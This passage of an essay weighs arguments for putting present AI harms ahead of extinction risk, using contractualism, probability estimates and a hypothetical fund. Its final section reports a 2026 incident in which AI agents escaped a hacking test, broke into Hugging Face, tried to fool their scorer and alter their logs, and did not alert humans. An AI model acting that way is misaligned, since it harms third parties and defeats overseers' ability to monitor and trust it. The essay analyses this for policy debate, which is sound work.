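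Contractualists disagree about how large a claim must be to compete with a stronger one. In Amy's case, Rethink Priorities treats a 1 in 100 risk as probably too small to compete with her 1 in 2. The strictest version of the theory never adds claims up, so it would favour the patients over the policy too. But it would also favour saving one person from two broken legs over saving a million people from one broken leg each. Most people find that quite implausible, as Francis (2024) notes in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Like lexical priority, the strictest version protects Judith's vote from any estimate only by giving absurd answers in other cases.

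Rethink Priorities concedes that work on extinction from AI would "clearly" come first, even for contractualists, if the risk were large enough, the work reduced it enough, and extinction came soon enough to kill people already alive. It assumes that a typical effort removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, the same share as Programme B, and doubts that most people's views about the risk and their own influence would put this work first. That may be right for individual donors, but a government that can regulate AI companies might remove a much larger share of the risk.

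This argument also gives injustice no special importance. In another of the post's examples, Bill has thrown a rock through Ann's window out of malice. He can either repair the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a new window, but he should save Carl. On this view, the patients have strong claims mainly because they will die, and people dying of malaria have equally strong ones. A man who spends 86 days in jail after a false facial recognition match has a weaker claim than either group. Judith can add that being wronged strengthens a claim, but the example suggests that it doesn't always settle whom to help.

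### The volcano and the lottery

Refusing to add claims together leads to the same problem for natural disasters as for road safety. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a city of ten million people below a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can pay either for engineering work that would fully protect the city or for treatment that would save one dying man, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but it would reduce each resident's risk of death by only 1 in 2,000. Contractualism seems to require the government to save Donald, which Curran admits is hard to accept.

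Her main answer is that a government can justify a whole programme of protection even if it cannot justify each project separately. With about 6,000 such cities and independent volcanoes, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one eruption, so the government could expect the programme to save real people. She doubts that this defence works for extinction research, because each project achieves so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them. The defence also has a limit she does not mention, because humanity can go extinct only once. Even a programme that removed the whole of a 0.38 per cent risk would have only a 0.38 per cent chance of having saved anybody. A programme that removed a 20 per cent risk would be much easier to justify.

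Curran also points out that engineers know how to make buildings that withstand earthquakes, but nobody can reliably control the distant future. This is a good reason to doubt projects meant to help people thousands of years from now. It applies less clearly to a law that might prevent a disaster in the next ten years.

Francis, an Oxford philosopher, rejects the contractualist conclusion with a case much like the two-programme fund. There is one chance in 10,000 that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either save the Texans or remove the danger to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation. Francis thinks the rescuer should protect the New Yorkers.

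The argument begins with a different case, in which someone can either stop a lottery that will kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random or save one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one in 10,000 chance of dying, so a person who looks only at individual prospects must save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis calls this conclusion "surely false". Frick answers that individual complaints are only one part of morality and that people also have reasons simply to do good. Francis replies that if those other reasons settle the case correctly, the comparison of complaints contributes nothing.

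Judith can support stopping the lottery, as she could support a safer road, and still save the Texans, because the danger to New York will probably kill nobody. Francis also argues against treating the two cases so differently, on the ground that a person's claim should not become stronger or weaker because other people happen to share the same risk. This argument assumes that many serious harms can outweigh a few slightly worse ones, so it will not persuade someone who rejects all adding up of harms across people.

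Curran ends one of her papers by suggesting that no moral theory may be able to do everything people want. They want a theory that never lets a minor inconvenience to a crowd outweigh a man's life, but that also allows governments to prepare for unlikely disasters. Judith's position meets the first demand more easily, and her opponents' position meets the second more easily.

### The same people would die

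Opponents of putting present harms first often object that extinction would kill marginalised people along with everyone else. Marginalised people might die first in a catastrophe short of extinction, since poor people have the least food, shelter and medical care to fall back on.

The objection is very strong if Judith cares about marginalised people as a group. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and a billion of the eight billion people alive are marginalised. Programme B would then save 10,000 of them in expectation, compared with 100 under Programme A. But the objection fails if she cares about these particular patients, because they will die if the fund chooses the research, whether or not extinction happens.

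The objection works differently for harms that people survive, because the same person could gain from either programme. At a 10 per cent risk, Programme B would raise Jalil Richardson's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, and few people would spend 86 days in jail, as he did, for that gain. Many more might do so for a gain of 1 in 100. This comparison doesn't add up different people's claims, so a contractualist could make it too, and the answer again depends on the probabilities.

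Judith can reply, as she could about repair, that there will always be another emergency and relief may never arrive. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog post mostly about obligations to future generations, warns that talk of such obligations can become "cover for deferring justice" to communities already harmed by pollution and resource extraction, though it adds that this doesn't show the obligations don't exist. Kaspersen and Wallach, in their Carnegie Council essay, suspect that some AI investors welcome talk of distant dangers because it makes the public less worried about immediate ones. They offer little direct evidence of investors' motives beyond noting that the same billionaires fund both AI development and institutes that study its existential risks.

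The reply is a good reason to distrust a promise of help later, but it may justify guaranteeing the audits only a share of the money. A fund that chose the audits every other year would save 500 patients in ten years, however the estimates of extinction risk changed, and would still pay for research in the other five. That gives Judith a limited version of "whatever the probability", although even this would be hard to defend if the fund thought extinction was 90 per cent likely.

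Kaspersen and Wallach also write that care for people alive today is a prerequisite for "any viable future". If they mean that unjust societies are less likely to survive, the audits would be a way to reduce extinction risk, and the fund would have to ask by how much. Judith's argument would then be about consequences, not about what the fund owes the patients.

### Tegmark's remark

Max Tegmark may have been claiming the same kind of absolute precedence for extinction risk when he said that other issues "cease to even matter" after extinction. Silva and Oduro quote the remark from a 2023 interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, in which he also said that extinction was not in the very distant future.

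If he meant that extinction comes first however unlikely it is, his claim has the same faults as Judith's. At a probability of one in a million, the fund would have to let 100 patients die and choose Programme B, which would save less than one life in expectation. Kaspersen and Wallach think some spending on asteroid defence is sensible, but they call it absurd for governments to spend a quarter of all human resources on it. If preventing extinction always came first, governments could have to spend that much or more.

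The remark does not support such a strong conclusion. A dead person doesn't need a dentist, but nobody concludes that people should spend nothing on their teeth until they have removed every risk of dying. It is also doubtful that everything would cease to matter if humanity died out, since it would still be true that the Dutch tax office had wronged thousands of parents.

Tegmark may have meant something more modest. He said that extinction was not far off, which suggests he thought it fairly likely and near, and someone who believes that can put extinction first by comparing expected losses. Silva and Oduro object that such reasoning discounts harm to a single group. Their objection is fair against the absolute claim but less so against the modest one, which allows a large enough harm to one group to outweigh a small enough risk to everybody.

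### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot vote, sue or protest, so someone who thinks justice means giving a voice to those who lack one might expect future people's claims to be among the first to count. The podcast The Minefield quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's view that neither their absence nor our ignorance of who they will be "rules out the appropriateness of recognizing rights on their part".

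Longtermists rely on the number of people who could live in the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the benefits of malaria nets as a rough upper limit on what money can achieve in the near future, and argue that reducing existential risk can achieve much more. Their very conservative estimate, as Curran reports it, is that at least 100 trillion people are still to come.

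Contractualists can accept that future people have claims and still deny that they take priority because there are so many of them. Curran assumes that a future person has the same kind of complaint as a living one. She sets aside the non-identity problem, which is that a policy affecting who is born seems not to harm the people born because of it, since they would not otherwise have existed. She argues that helping people now still takes priority over longtermist projects, because those projects improve each future person's prospects by only a tiny amount.

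Rethink Priorities goes further and argues that any particular future person is so unlikely to exist that their claim has almost no weight. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even one couple could have any of some 700 million billion genetically different children. But if a company buries poison that will leak in 50 years, the same reasoning would give almost no weight to the claims of the children it harms, because no particular child is likely to be born nearby. The company still seems to wrong whichever children are born there.

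That example also shows why justice to future people is a stronger objection to leaving poison behind than to extinction. A leak would have real victims who could complain, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later will never exist, and it is unclear who would have a complaint on their behalf. Someone can still think their absence would be a terrible loss, but that is a judgement about the value of the future, not about what justice owes anyone.

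Future people can suffer from the harms that Judith wants to stop. If insurers keep using a biased algorithm for decades, they will wrongly refuse care to patients who have not been born yet, and those patients will have as much reason to complain as today's. This gives Judith a reason to count future people, and if she does, she can't dismiss everyone who might die in an extinction in 2095 just because most of them have not been born.

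## How the three arguments get mixed up

Petra, Emil and Judith each keep to one argument, but people who write about AI for the public seldom do. A writer may say in one paragraph that extinction is unlikely, in the next that its probability can't be known, and in a third that attention to it distracts from injustice. A reader who rejects one of these claims then can't tell whether the case for putting present harms first still stands.

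### What speakers leave out

The three arguments get mixed up partly because people often leave premises unstated. The September 2026 version of a podcast study by Koçak and colleagues covered episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately identified each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and wrote the final version. For 76 per cent of the 1,943 conclusions, the guest had left at least one premise unstated and the models supplied it.

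The researchers then took the 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were hopeful and 106 worried, and paired each hopeful conclusion with each worried one from a different guest. The models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They traced each of these clashes to its roots, the disagreements that did not follow from any other. On average, claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 per cent of the roots and forecasts 25.7 per cent. Value judgements made up 11.1 per cent, less than the 16.6 per cent expected from their share of the premises.

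This doesn't show that values matter little in the dispute over priorities, where a critic may be talking about arrests while an opponent talks about extinction. There is a hint of this problem in the study. On whether AI will damage human relationships, hopeful and worried guests contradicted each other in only 265 of 1,030 pairs, which Koçak and colleagues take as a sign that the two sides were often making different claims.

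The models also filled the gaps as if each guest meant to be consistent. This is fair to the speaker, but it can hide confusion, because a reader who always supplies the premise an argument needs may never notice that the speaker has switched to another argument.

### What "speculative" means

Critics often call extinction from AI "speculative", which can mean at least four things. On NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of people who refused machines, warned against dwelling on "speculative future potential risk" instead of what AI may already be doing. His examples were data centres that leave people without clean water or push up their bills. He was contrasting the future with the present, without claiming anything about how likely the future harm is.

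Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) use "speculative" in two ways in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the use of algorithms. They call the future existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with general mental abilities, a "speculative assumption" with no basis in evidence. Later they complain that longtermists put extinction first "no matter how speculative the probability", which is a complaint about the probability estimate.

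| Meaning of "speculative" | Example | Argument it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Twenty heads in a row, about one chance in a million | Probabilistic ground |
| Impossible to estimate | A red ball from an urn of unknown contents | Epistemic ground |
| Unsupported by evidence | A stranger's baseless claim that it will rain tomorrow | Either of these, with a further step |
| Not yet happened | An eclipse that astronomers predict for 2090 | None by itself |

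The examples show how much the meanings differ. The eclipse is practically certain even though it is more than sixty years away. The stranger has no evidence for the claim that it will rain, but it may well rain.

The third meaning causes the most trouble. When a claim has no evidence behind it, people fall back on what they already know, which usually makes a dramatic claim, such as an alien landing, seem very unlikely. An unsupported claim can therefore lead to Petra's argument, or to Emil's if background knowledge doesn't help either. Someone can answer the charge that extinction risk is unsupported by pointing to evidence, such as the AI agents that broke into another company in 2026, but that wouldn't satisfy a critic who meant that the probability is too low to matter.

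### Very unlikely and impossible to estimate

According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her 2026 book about prediction that the superforecasters, who put extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent by the end of the century, are "probably closer to an accurate prediction". She adds that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". If people knew nothing, they would have no reason to prefer the low figure to a high one.

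In Véliz's defence, someone without a thermometer can still tell that 15 degrees is a better guess than 40. Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected every forecaster's numbers but still trusted some forecasters more than others. But anyone who makes such comparisons knows something, so "clueless" is too strong.

"Very unlikely" and "cannot be estimated" can contradict each other, depending on how strictly a writer means them. For the fund, "very unlikely" means below the break-even probability of 1 in 8,000. Someone can say without contradiction that the risk is below that but that they don't know how far below. But an upper limit is itself an estimate, and a hard one to support. Emil claims the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above or below 1 in 8,000, so nobody can consistently hold both his view and Petra's.

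A critic might call extinction "very unlikely and speculative". If "speculative" means unsupported by evidence, the two claims are consistent, because the lack of evidence could be her reason for thinking extinction unlikely. They are also consistent if "speculative" means that extinction hasn't happened yet, but then the word adds nothing. If it means that nobody can say whether the risk is large or small, she contradicts herself, unless she offers the second claim only to readers who reject the first.

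The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) shows a better way to combine the arguments from low probability and from the lack of a usable estimate. It answers "No" to the question of whether AI is poised to wipe out humanity. It also quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on "critical untestable assumptions". On its own, that objection would count against a confident "no" as well. But Vermeer and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that each would need human action, and that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. Such constraints can be a reason to expect a low risk even when nobody can justify a figure, although the researchers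 also wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out".

People who fear extinction make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Hinton defended a 10 per cent estimate while admitting, as Harford notes, that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. The two remarks are compatible if he meant only that the evidence doesn't exclude 10 per cent, but the audience probably heard something stronger. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the BBC presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

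### Three grounds in one position paper

AlgorithmWatch's paper contains all three grounds, together with the trade-off premise that they share.

| Passage in the position paper | Part of the argument |
|---|---|
| Figures for AGI come from polls of experts, not from repeated trials | Epistemic ground |
| Longtermists give overwhelming value to preventing "low-probability extinction events" | Probabilistic ground, if the low probability is the objection |
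| Benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights | Justice ground |
| Treating future disasters as calculable takes resources from present harms | Trade-off premise |
| Rights violations could lead to the collapse of civilisation about as plausibly as misaligned AI could | Comparison of two probabilities |

On the epistemic ground, Loi and colleagues borrow the point that extinction by AI has no reference class, so they can't also know that its probability is low. They may be using "low-probability" only to describe what longtermists believe. The comparison in the last row is harder to defend, because it treats two chains of events as about equally likely when neither has a reference class. They could reply that a rough comparison needs no figures, and they concede that the point would need research. But their opponents could then make rough comparisons too, such as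 that extinction by AI is more likely than extinction by asteroid.

They mainly object to a calculation in which even a 1 per cent chance of affecting "virtually infinite future generations" outweighs everything in the present. Many people who worry about extinction would agree that this reasoning justifies too much. But the fund counts only people alive today, and at 1 per cent its research programme would still rank far above the audits. Objecting to counting future generations doesn't change that result.

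Loi and colleagues raise two objections to putting extinction risk first, that the estimates of that risk are poor and that basic rights take precedence over any total of benefits. The second objection, if correct, applies however good the estimates are. The paper doesn't say whether either objection would be enough alone, so a reader who thinks forecasts have improved since 2025 can't tell how much of the case is left.

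Their conclusion also changes. Near the start they reject AGI as "the sole focus", which hardly anyone would dispute. At the end they describe the work of building accountability and protecting rights, and write that this "is where our attention belongs". That claim is much closer to putting present harms first and needs a much stronger argument.

### Arguments about who is speaking

Many critics ask who benefits from talk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on the harms of AI and the hype around it. She said in a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that company heads were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying for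 "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts could not hold them liable under existing laws. She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over its regulators.

These remarks rely on different claims. Unreliable systems are less likely to outwit humanity, which supports the probabilistic ground. But unreliability is also part of the usual case for worrying, since Brauner and Chan start from the fact that developers can't make a system do what they intend. The remarks about lobbying, that talk of superintelligence helps companies escape the law, concern the trade-off premise. In September, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru also said that the superintelligence in these stories does not yet exist, which is true but doesn't show whether anyone will build one.

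In November, Timnit Gebru told CNN that hypothetical scenarios draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of power, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked her whether the "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

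Suspicion of motives is a good reason to give less weight to what an interested party says. Suppose a man puts the risk at 1 per cent before hearing from AI companies, then raises it to 10 per cent because their staff sound frightened. If he learns that they were trying to impress investors, he should go back to 1 per cent, not to zero, because his original reasons still apply.

Philip Ball, a science writer, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Prospect* magazine in October 2026. He objects that reporters showed little interest in where Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. Knowing how to train a model is indeed different from knowing how societies respond to danger. This criticism supports the epistemic ground, since it implies that the forecasters' job doesn't give their numbers authority. But Ball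 also writes that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". The risk could still be 5 per cent even if the framing is misleading and the industry imposed it. The article's title, which Ball may not have chosen, does make a claim about the risk, because it says that we will not die from AI.

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", combined several of these claims. The editors argued that talk of doomsday distracts governments from present harms, which is the trade-off premise. They also objected that it lets company executives dominate the discussion while other communities are left out, which is one of Judith's reasons. By calling such talk "fearmongering", they implied that the fear is excessive, a claim that depends on either a low probability or a lack of evidence. Price's complaint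 that the editors lacked the expertise to be so sure applies only to this last claim, because they needed no expertise in superintelligence to notice who was taking part in the debate.

### Changing the meaning of "existential"

Some critics call present harms "existential". The title of Gebru's interview, which the programme may have written, describes company heads who avoid oversight as "the real existential risk".

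Calling present AI harms "existential" doesn't show which problem should come first. Suppose a hospital treats emergencies before other cases, and a manager decides that sprained ankles will now count as emergencies. The sprains are no more serious than before, and doctors still have to decide whether to treat one before a heart attack. People who say that existential risks come first usually mean that the death of humanity would be uniquely bad, and that reason doesn't automatically apply to other problems given the same name.

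A writer can have a good reason to use "existential" more widely. People speak of existential threats to a nation, a language or a company. Silva and Oduro's objection to the narrow use rests on a moral claim that destroying one community can be catastrophic in itself. That claim might justify putting some present harms first, but readers have to assess it directly, however the word is used.

One can also keep the usual meaning and argue that present harms increase the danger. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations erode democracy, that weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and that humanity then can't deal with threats to its existence. Richards and colleagues likewise think that attention to present concerns could reduce longer-term risks. If these causal claims are right, Petra should count the reduction in risk as part of the audits' value.

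People who worry about extinction also use the word loosely. AI Impacts' survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as death. The Irish Times reports that nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, and compares this with the superforecasters' much lower figures. The superforecasters gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, and a 2.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by the same date. Part of the gap may come from the different outcomes and deadlines in the questions.

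### Replies that answer a different argument

Defenders of work on extinction risk also answer arguments that their critics did not make. When Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone within the decade, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior staff express more fear in private than in public.

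If he is right, the fear is not a sales technique. But sincere people can be mistaken, so this does not answer Ball's question about what the fear is based on. Coxon's other points are more relevant to Ball's objection. He cites visible progress in hacking and other fields, and the attack on Hugging Face, as evidence of what such systems may become able to do.

Appealing to the stakes is also a poor reply to an objection about evidence. If a critic says that nobody has shown how a language model could end up killing everyone, it doesn't help to say how bad that would be, since an alien invasion could be just as bad. High stakes do reduce how much evidence people should require before they act, as Price argues, but they don't add any evidence. Someone who appeals to them still has to show that the existing evidence meets the lower standard.

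Hinton's remark that machines much smarter than people threaten humanity more seriously than bias does has a different fault. Petra would find it relevant because it concerns the size of a loss to humanity as a whole, though she would also ask how likely the loss is. Judith could accept it and still vote the same way, because she argues that the patients have a stronger claim, not that bias threatens more people. To change her mind, an opponent has to discuss what people owe one another.

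Critics can make the same error in reverse. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, a list of wrongful arrests doesn't show that the figure is too high, though it could show that other things matter as well.

Some arguments from justice even favour work on extinction. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared them with those whose lives bankers gambled with before the 2008 crash. She may have meant several kinds of risk, but if AI could kill everyone, her complaint applies to that danger most of all. The complaint has force only if the danger is real, so it would be strange to combine it with the claim that the danger deserves no weight.

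### Using several arguments without contradiction

A critic can use all three grounds by putting them in order and supposing, at each step, that the previous one has failed:

1. Extinction from AI is very unlikely, so effort on present harms does more good.
2. Even if it may not be very unlikely, nobody can estimate its probability, so it deserves no weight.
3. Even if somebody could estimate it, and the figure was substantial, the people AI already harms would have the stronger claim.

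The words "even if" remove the contradiction between Petra's and Emil's claims, because the critic now asserts only the first and says what she would conclude without it.

Freud told a joke about a man whose neighbour complains that he returned a borrowed kettle with a hole in it. The man answers that he returned it undamaged, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Any one of these answers would clear him, but he can't use them as fallbacks because he knows whether he borrowed the kettle. A critic of AI can use her arguments as fallbacks, since she may be unsure whether extinction is very unlikely.

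Each step of this method has to work without the earlier ones. If an opponent objects to the second step by asking why an unknown danger deserves no weight, the critic can't reply that the danger is very unlikely, because she has just supposed that it may not be. The third step should claim that justice comes first even if the risk of extinction is substantial, not however high the risk is, because strict priority for justice leads to absurd results when extinction is nearly certain.

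Opponents could use the same method and argue that the risk is high, that research would come first even at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and that caution would favour research even if nobody could give a figure. To answer Judith, they would also have to argue that enough lives are at stake to outweigh a claim of justice.

Few speakers offer more than one line of argument. Koçak and colleagues found that only 118 of the 1,943 conclusions had more than one chain of premises behind them. Yann LeCun was an exception. He gave three arguments for his view that people can manage the dangers of AI, while his opponent Roman Yampolskiy gave a single long one.

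### How much a shared premise weakens the case

Three arguments for the same conclusion may share an assumption, so together they may offer less support than they seem to. Of the seven disagreements that the models listed between LeCun and Yampolskiy, four followed from a fifth, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun is wrong about that, much of his case is weakened.

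The trade-off premise has this role in the case for putting present harms first. Suppose a reader is 60 per cent sure of it and thinks that, if it is true, the first step has an even chance of being sound, the second an even chance if the first fails, and the third an even chance if both fail. Each step, taken together with the trade-off premise, then has a 30 per cent chance of success. She might reason that the chance that all three arguments fail is only 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the chance that at least one works is 66 per cent.

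This is wrong, because all three fail whenever the trade-off premise is false. The correct calculation is:

P(at least one argument works) = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.525

The table repeats the comparison for a reader who finds each step more convincing.

| Chance that each step works if the trade-off premise is true | Treating the three arguments as unrelated | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
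| 50 per cent | 66 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 86 per cent | 59.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 59.9 per cent |

The result never goes above 60 per cent, however good the steps are. A critic with three decent arguments would be more persuasive if they found evidence for the trade-off premise than if they looked for a fourth argument. These are the chances that the arguments work, not that the conclusion is true, because present harms might deserve to come first for some other reason.

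The limit applies to claims about whole societies but not to the two-programme fund, where the trade-off is certain.

All three arguments can also rest on distrust of the AI industry. A critic may think that companies exaggerate the danger, that their staff's estimates are worthless, and that their warnings draw attention away from the people the companies harm. All three beliefs become weaker if many of the warnings turn out to be sincere and to come from people with no commercial interest in AI. To see how much her arguments depend on this distrust, a critic can suppose that the industry's motives are good and ask which arguments she would still make.

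### The case for mixing arguments in politics

Campaigners could reply that the differences between the arguments matter academically but have little bearing on passing a law. A law needs a majority, whose members can have different reasons for supporting it. Petra and Emil contradict each other, but both can consistently vote for the audits. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described something similar in the human rights discussions of the 1940s, where people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights, provided that nobody asked them why.

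There are good reasons to mix the three arguments. If legislators had to settle whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction before they regulated facial recognition, they might never regulate it. An article that offers several reasons can also persuade readers who would each accept only one of them. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety left the reasons out of its 2023 statement, so people with quite different fears could sign it.

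This defence works better for groups than for individuals. A coalition can include people with contradictory views, but a single writer who claims both that the risk is tiny and that nobody can know its size has made a mistake, even if every reader agrees with one of the two claims. An organisation that publishes an argued paper under its own name falls somewhere in between, because its members may have different reasons but readers can reasonably expect the paper to be consistent.

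Mixing the arguments also helps opponents, who can refute the weakest one and claim to have refuted the whole case. A reader who never learned which argument mattered may believe them. Campaigners can avoid this by publishing the demand alone and letting supporters explain their own reasons separately, as the Center for AI Safety did.

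## What evidence and which policies each argument responds to

People who put present harms first for different reasons should react differently to the same news and want different laws. One test case is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack, when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own systems were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

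### A careless company or a dangerous technology

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professor Kate Klonick blames OpenAI. The company had disabled some safeguards for the test and set up the test environment badly, she argues, and then described the result as proof of how capable its models were. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. She thinks talk of rogue machines leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies, such as a switch to shut down an AI system that has become too powerful. She would rather require companies to report incidents, to let outsiders audit their tests, and to pay for the damage they cause. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar case in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, saying that basic engineering would have prevented the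 break-in.

The Platformer newsletter column *A big week for AI denialism* treats the incident as a blow to people who dismiss the risks of AI. Its author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers three dismissals he saw online. Some people called the break-in a marketing stunt, but he doubts that any publicity is worth losing control of a product that then attacks a partner. Others said there is nothing to worry about because agents have no intentions. He replies that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. Others said the agents had merely copied hacker stories from their training data, and he answers that this would make matters worse.

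The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Poor security explains how the AI got into someone else's system, but not why it did so. Klonick concedes that safety researchers who had warned about such an escape "can plausibly claim vindication".

Both pieces appeared in July, before outside researchers had looked at the evidence. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, then spent six days on the case. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* summarises their findings. Poor security doesn't explain the behaviour the investigators found. The agents could already work out the test answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the system that would score them. Agents repeatedly tried to alter the records of their actions, but mostly failed. A search of the records found three to six cases in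 which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Klonick. In September they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. If carelessness was the main cause, such incidents should become rare once companies take basic precautions. Platformer's reading would gain support if they continue.

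### What the incident changes for each official

Emil, who gives extinction risk no weight because nobody can estimate it, can no longer say that there is no evidence of AI systems acting outside the limits people set for them, but he can still say that nobody knows the probability of extinction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that another jump of the same size in the agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness might lead them to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is an expert's judgement of how close the incident came to a takeover. It doesn't give the probability that a takeover will happen, and a takeover might not kill everyone.

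Petra, who thinks extinction is very unlikely, has a way to work out how far the incident should move her. For small probabilities, the rule is approximately:

New estimate = old estimate × P(incident if AI will cause extinction) / P(incident if it won't)

Suppose that such a break-in was certain to happen if AI was going to cause extinction, and had a one in five chance of happening otherwise. Petra's estimate would then rise fivefold, from one in five million to one in a million, and she would still choose the audits. Her estimate would have to rise 625-fold to reach the break-even probability of 1 in 8,000. That would be justified only if she had thought such a break-in almost impossible unless AI was going to cause extinction.

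If AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners, as Klonick believes, break-ins like this will happen whether or not AI is heading for disaster, so a single break-in is little evidence either way.

The incident could matter more for Petra's argument if her low estimate depends on people noticing danger in time, as Richards and colleagues expect they will. OpenAI was slow to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the AI model they used to analyse the records had misled them. Narayanan and Kapoor draw some comfort from the same events, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. But they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Anyone whose argument relied on those precautions should now be less confident in it.

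None of this is evidence about the later steps to extinction, such as whether AI could do without the people who run power stations and chip factories.

Judith, who votes on grounds of justice, has no reason to change her position, because the patients are as badly wronged as before. The break-in is itself a present harm, and her duty to stop wrongs covers it, but critics who speak of marginalised people do not have technology companies in mind.

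### Cheap insurance and a trigger

Someone who puts present harms first because extinction is unlikely can still justify some spending on extinction risk. Suppose the fund has $10 million, so the audits save one life for every $100,000. At Petra's original estimate, the research in Programme B saves 0.16 of a life, so it is worth $16,000 to her. At one in a million, it is worth $80,000. She won't give it the whole budget, but she should fund anything that reduces the risk as much and costs less than the research is worth to her. She should also support measures whose other benefits justify their cost, such as a duty to report incidents, which would help the next company that agents attack even if extinction were impossible.

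Petra can also set a trigger, a condition chosen in advance for changing her vote. If each new piece of evidence multiplied her estimate by five, four pieces would multiply it by 625 and bring it to 1 in 8,000. The July break-in is the first, so three more would put the two programmes level. The pieces would have to be independent, because one careless company can produce many incidents with the same cause. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Petra might reasonably count all six as little more than one piece of evidence.

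Somebody trustworthy must also judge whether events have met a trigger. In its safety framework, OpenAI says that it will halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts thought that the July agents had such abilities, but OpenAI did not reply when Platformer asked whether they did. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would take the decision away from the company, but "imminent" leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

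Another weakness of triggers is that the warnings may run out. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, a rule that waits for three more will wait too long. Petra can answer that she thinks this unlikely, but the possibility is a good reason to tie the trigger to early signs, such as agents that succeed in hiding their records, rather than deaths.

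### Measures that help whatever the risk is

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case for policies that help whatever the risk is in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" rules against selling dangerous products. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

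1. It restricts people because of harms that someone anticipates, not harms that have happened or that someone has demonstrated.
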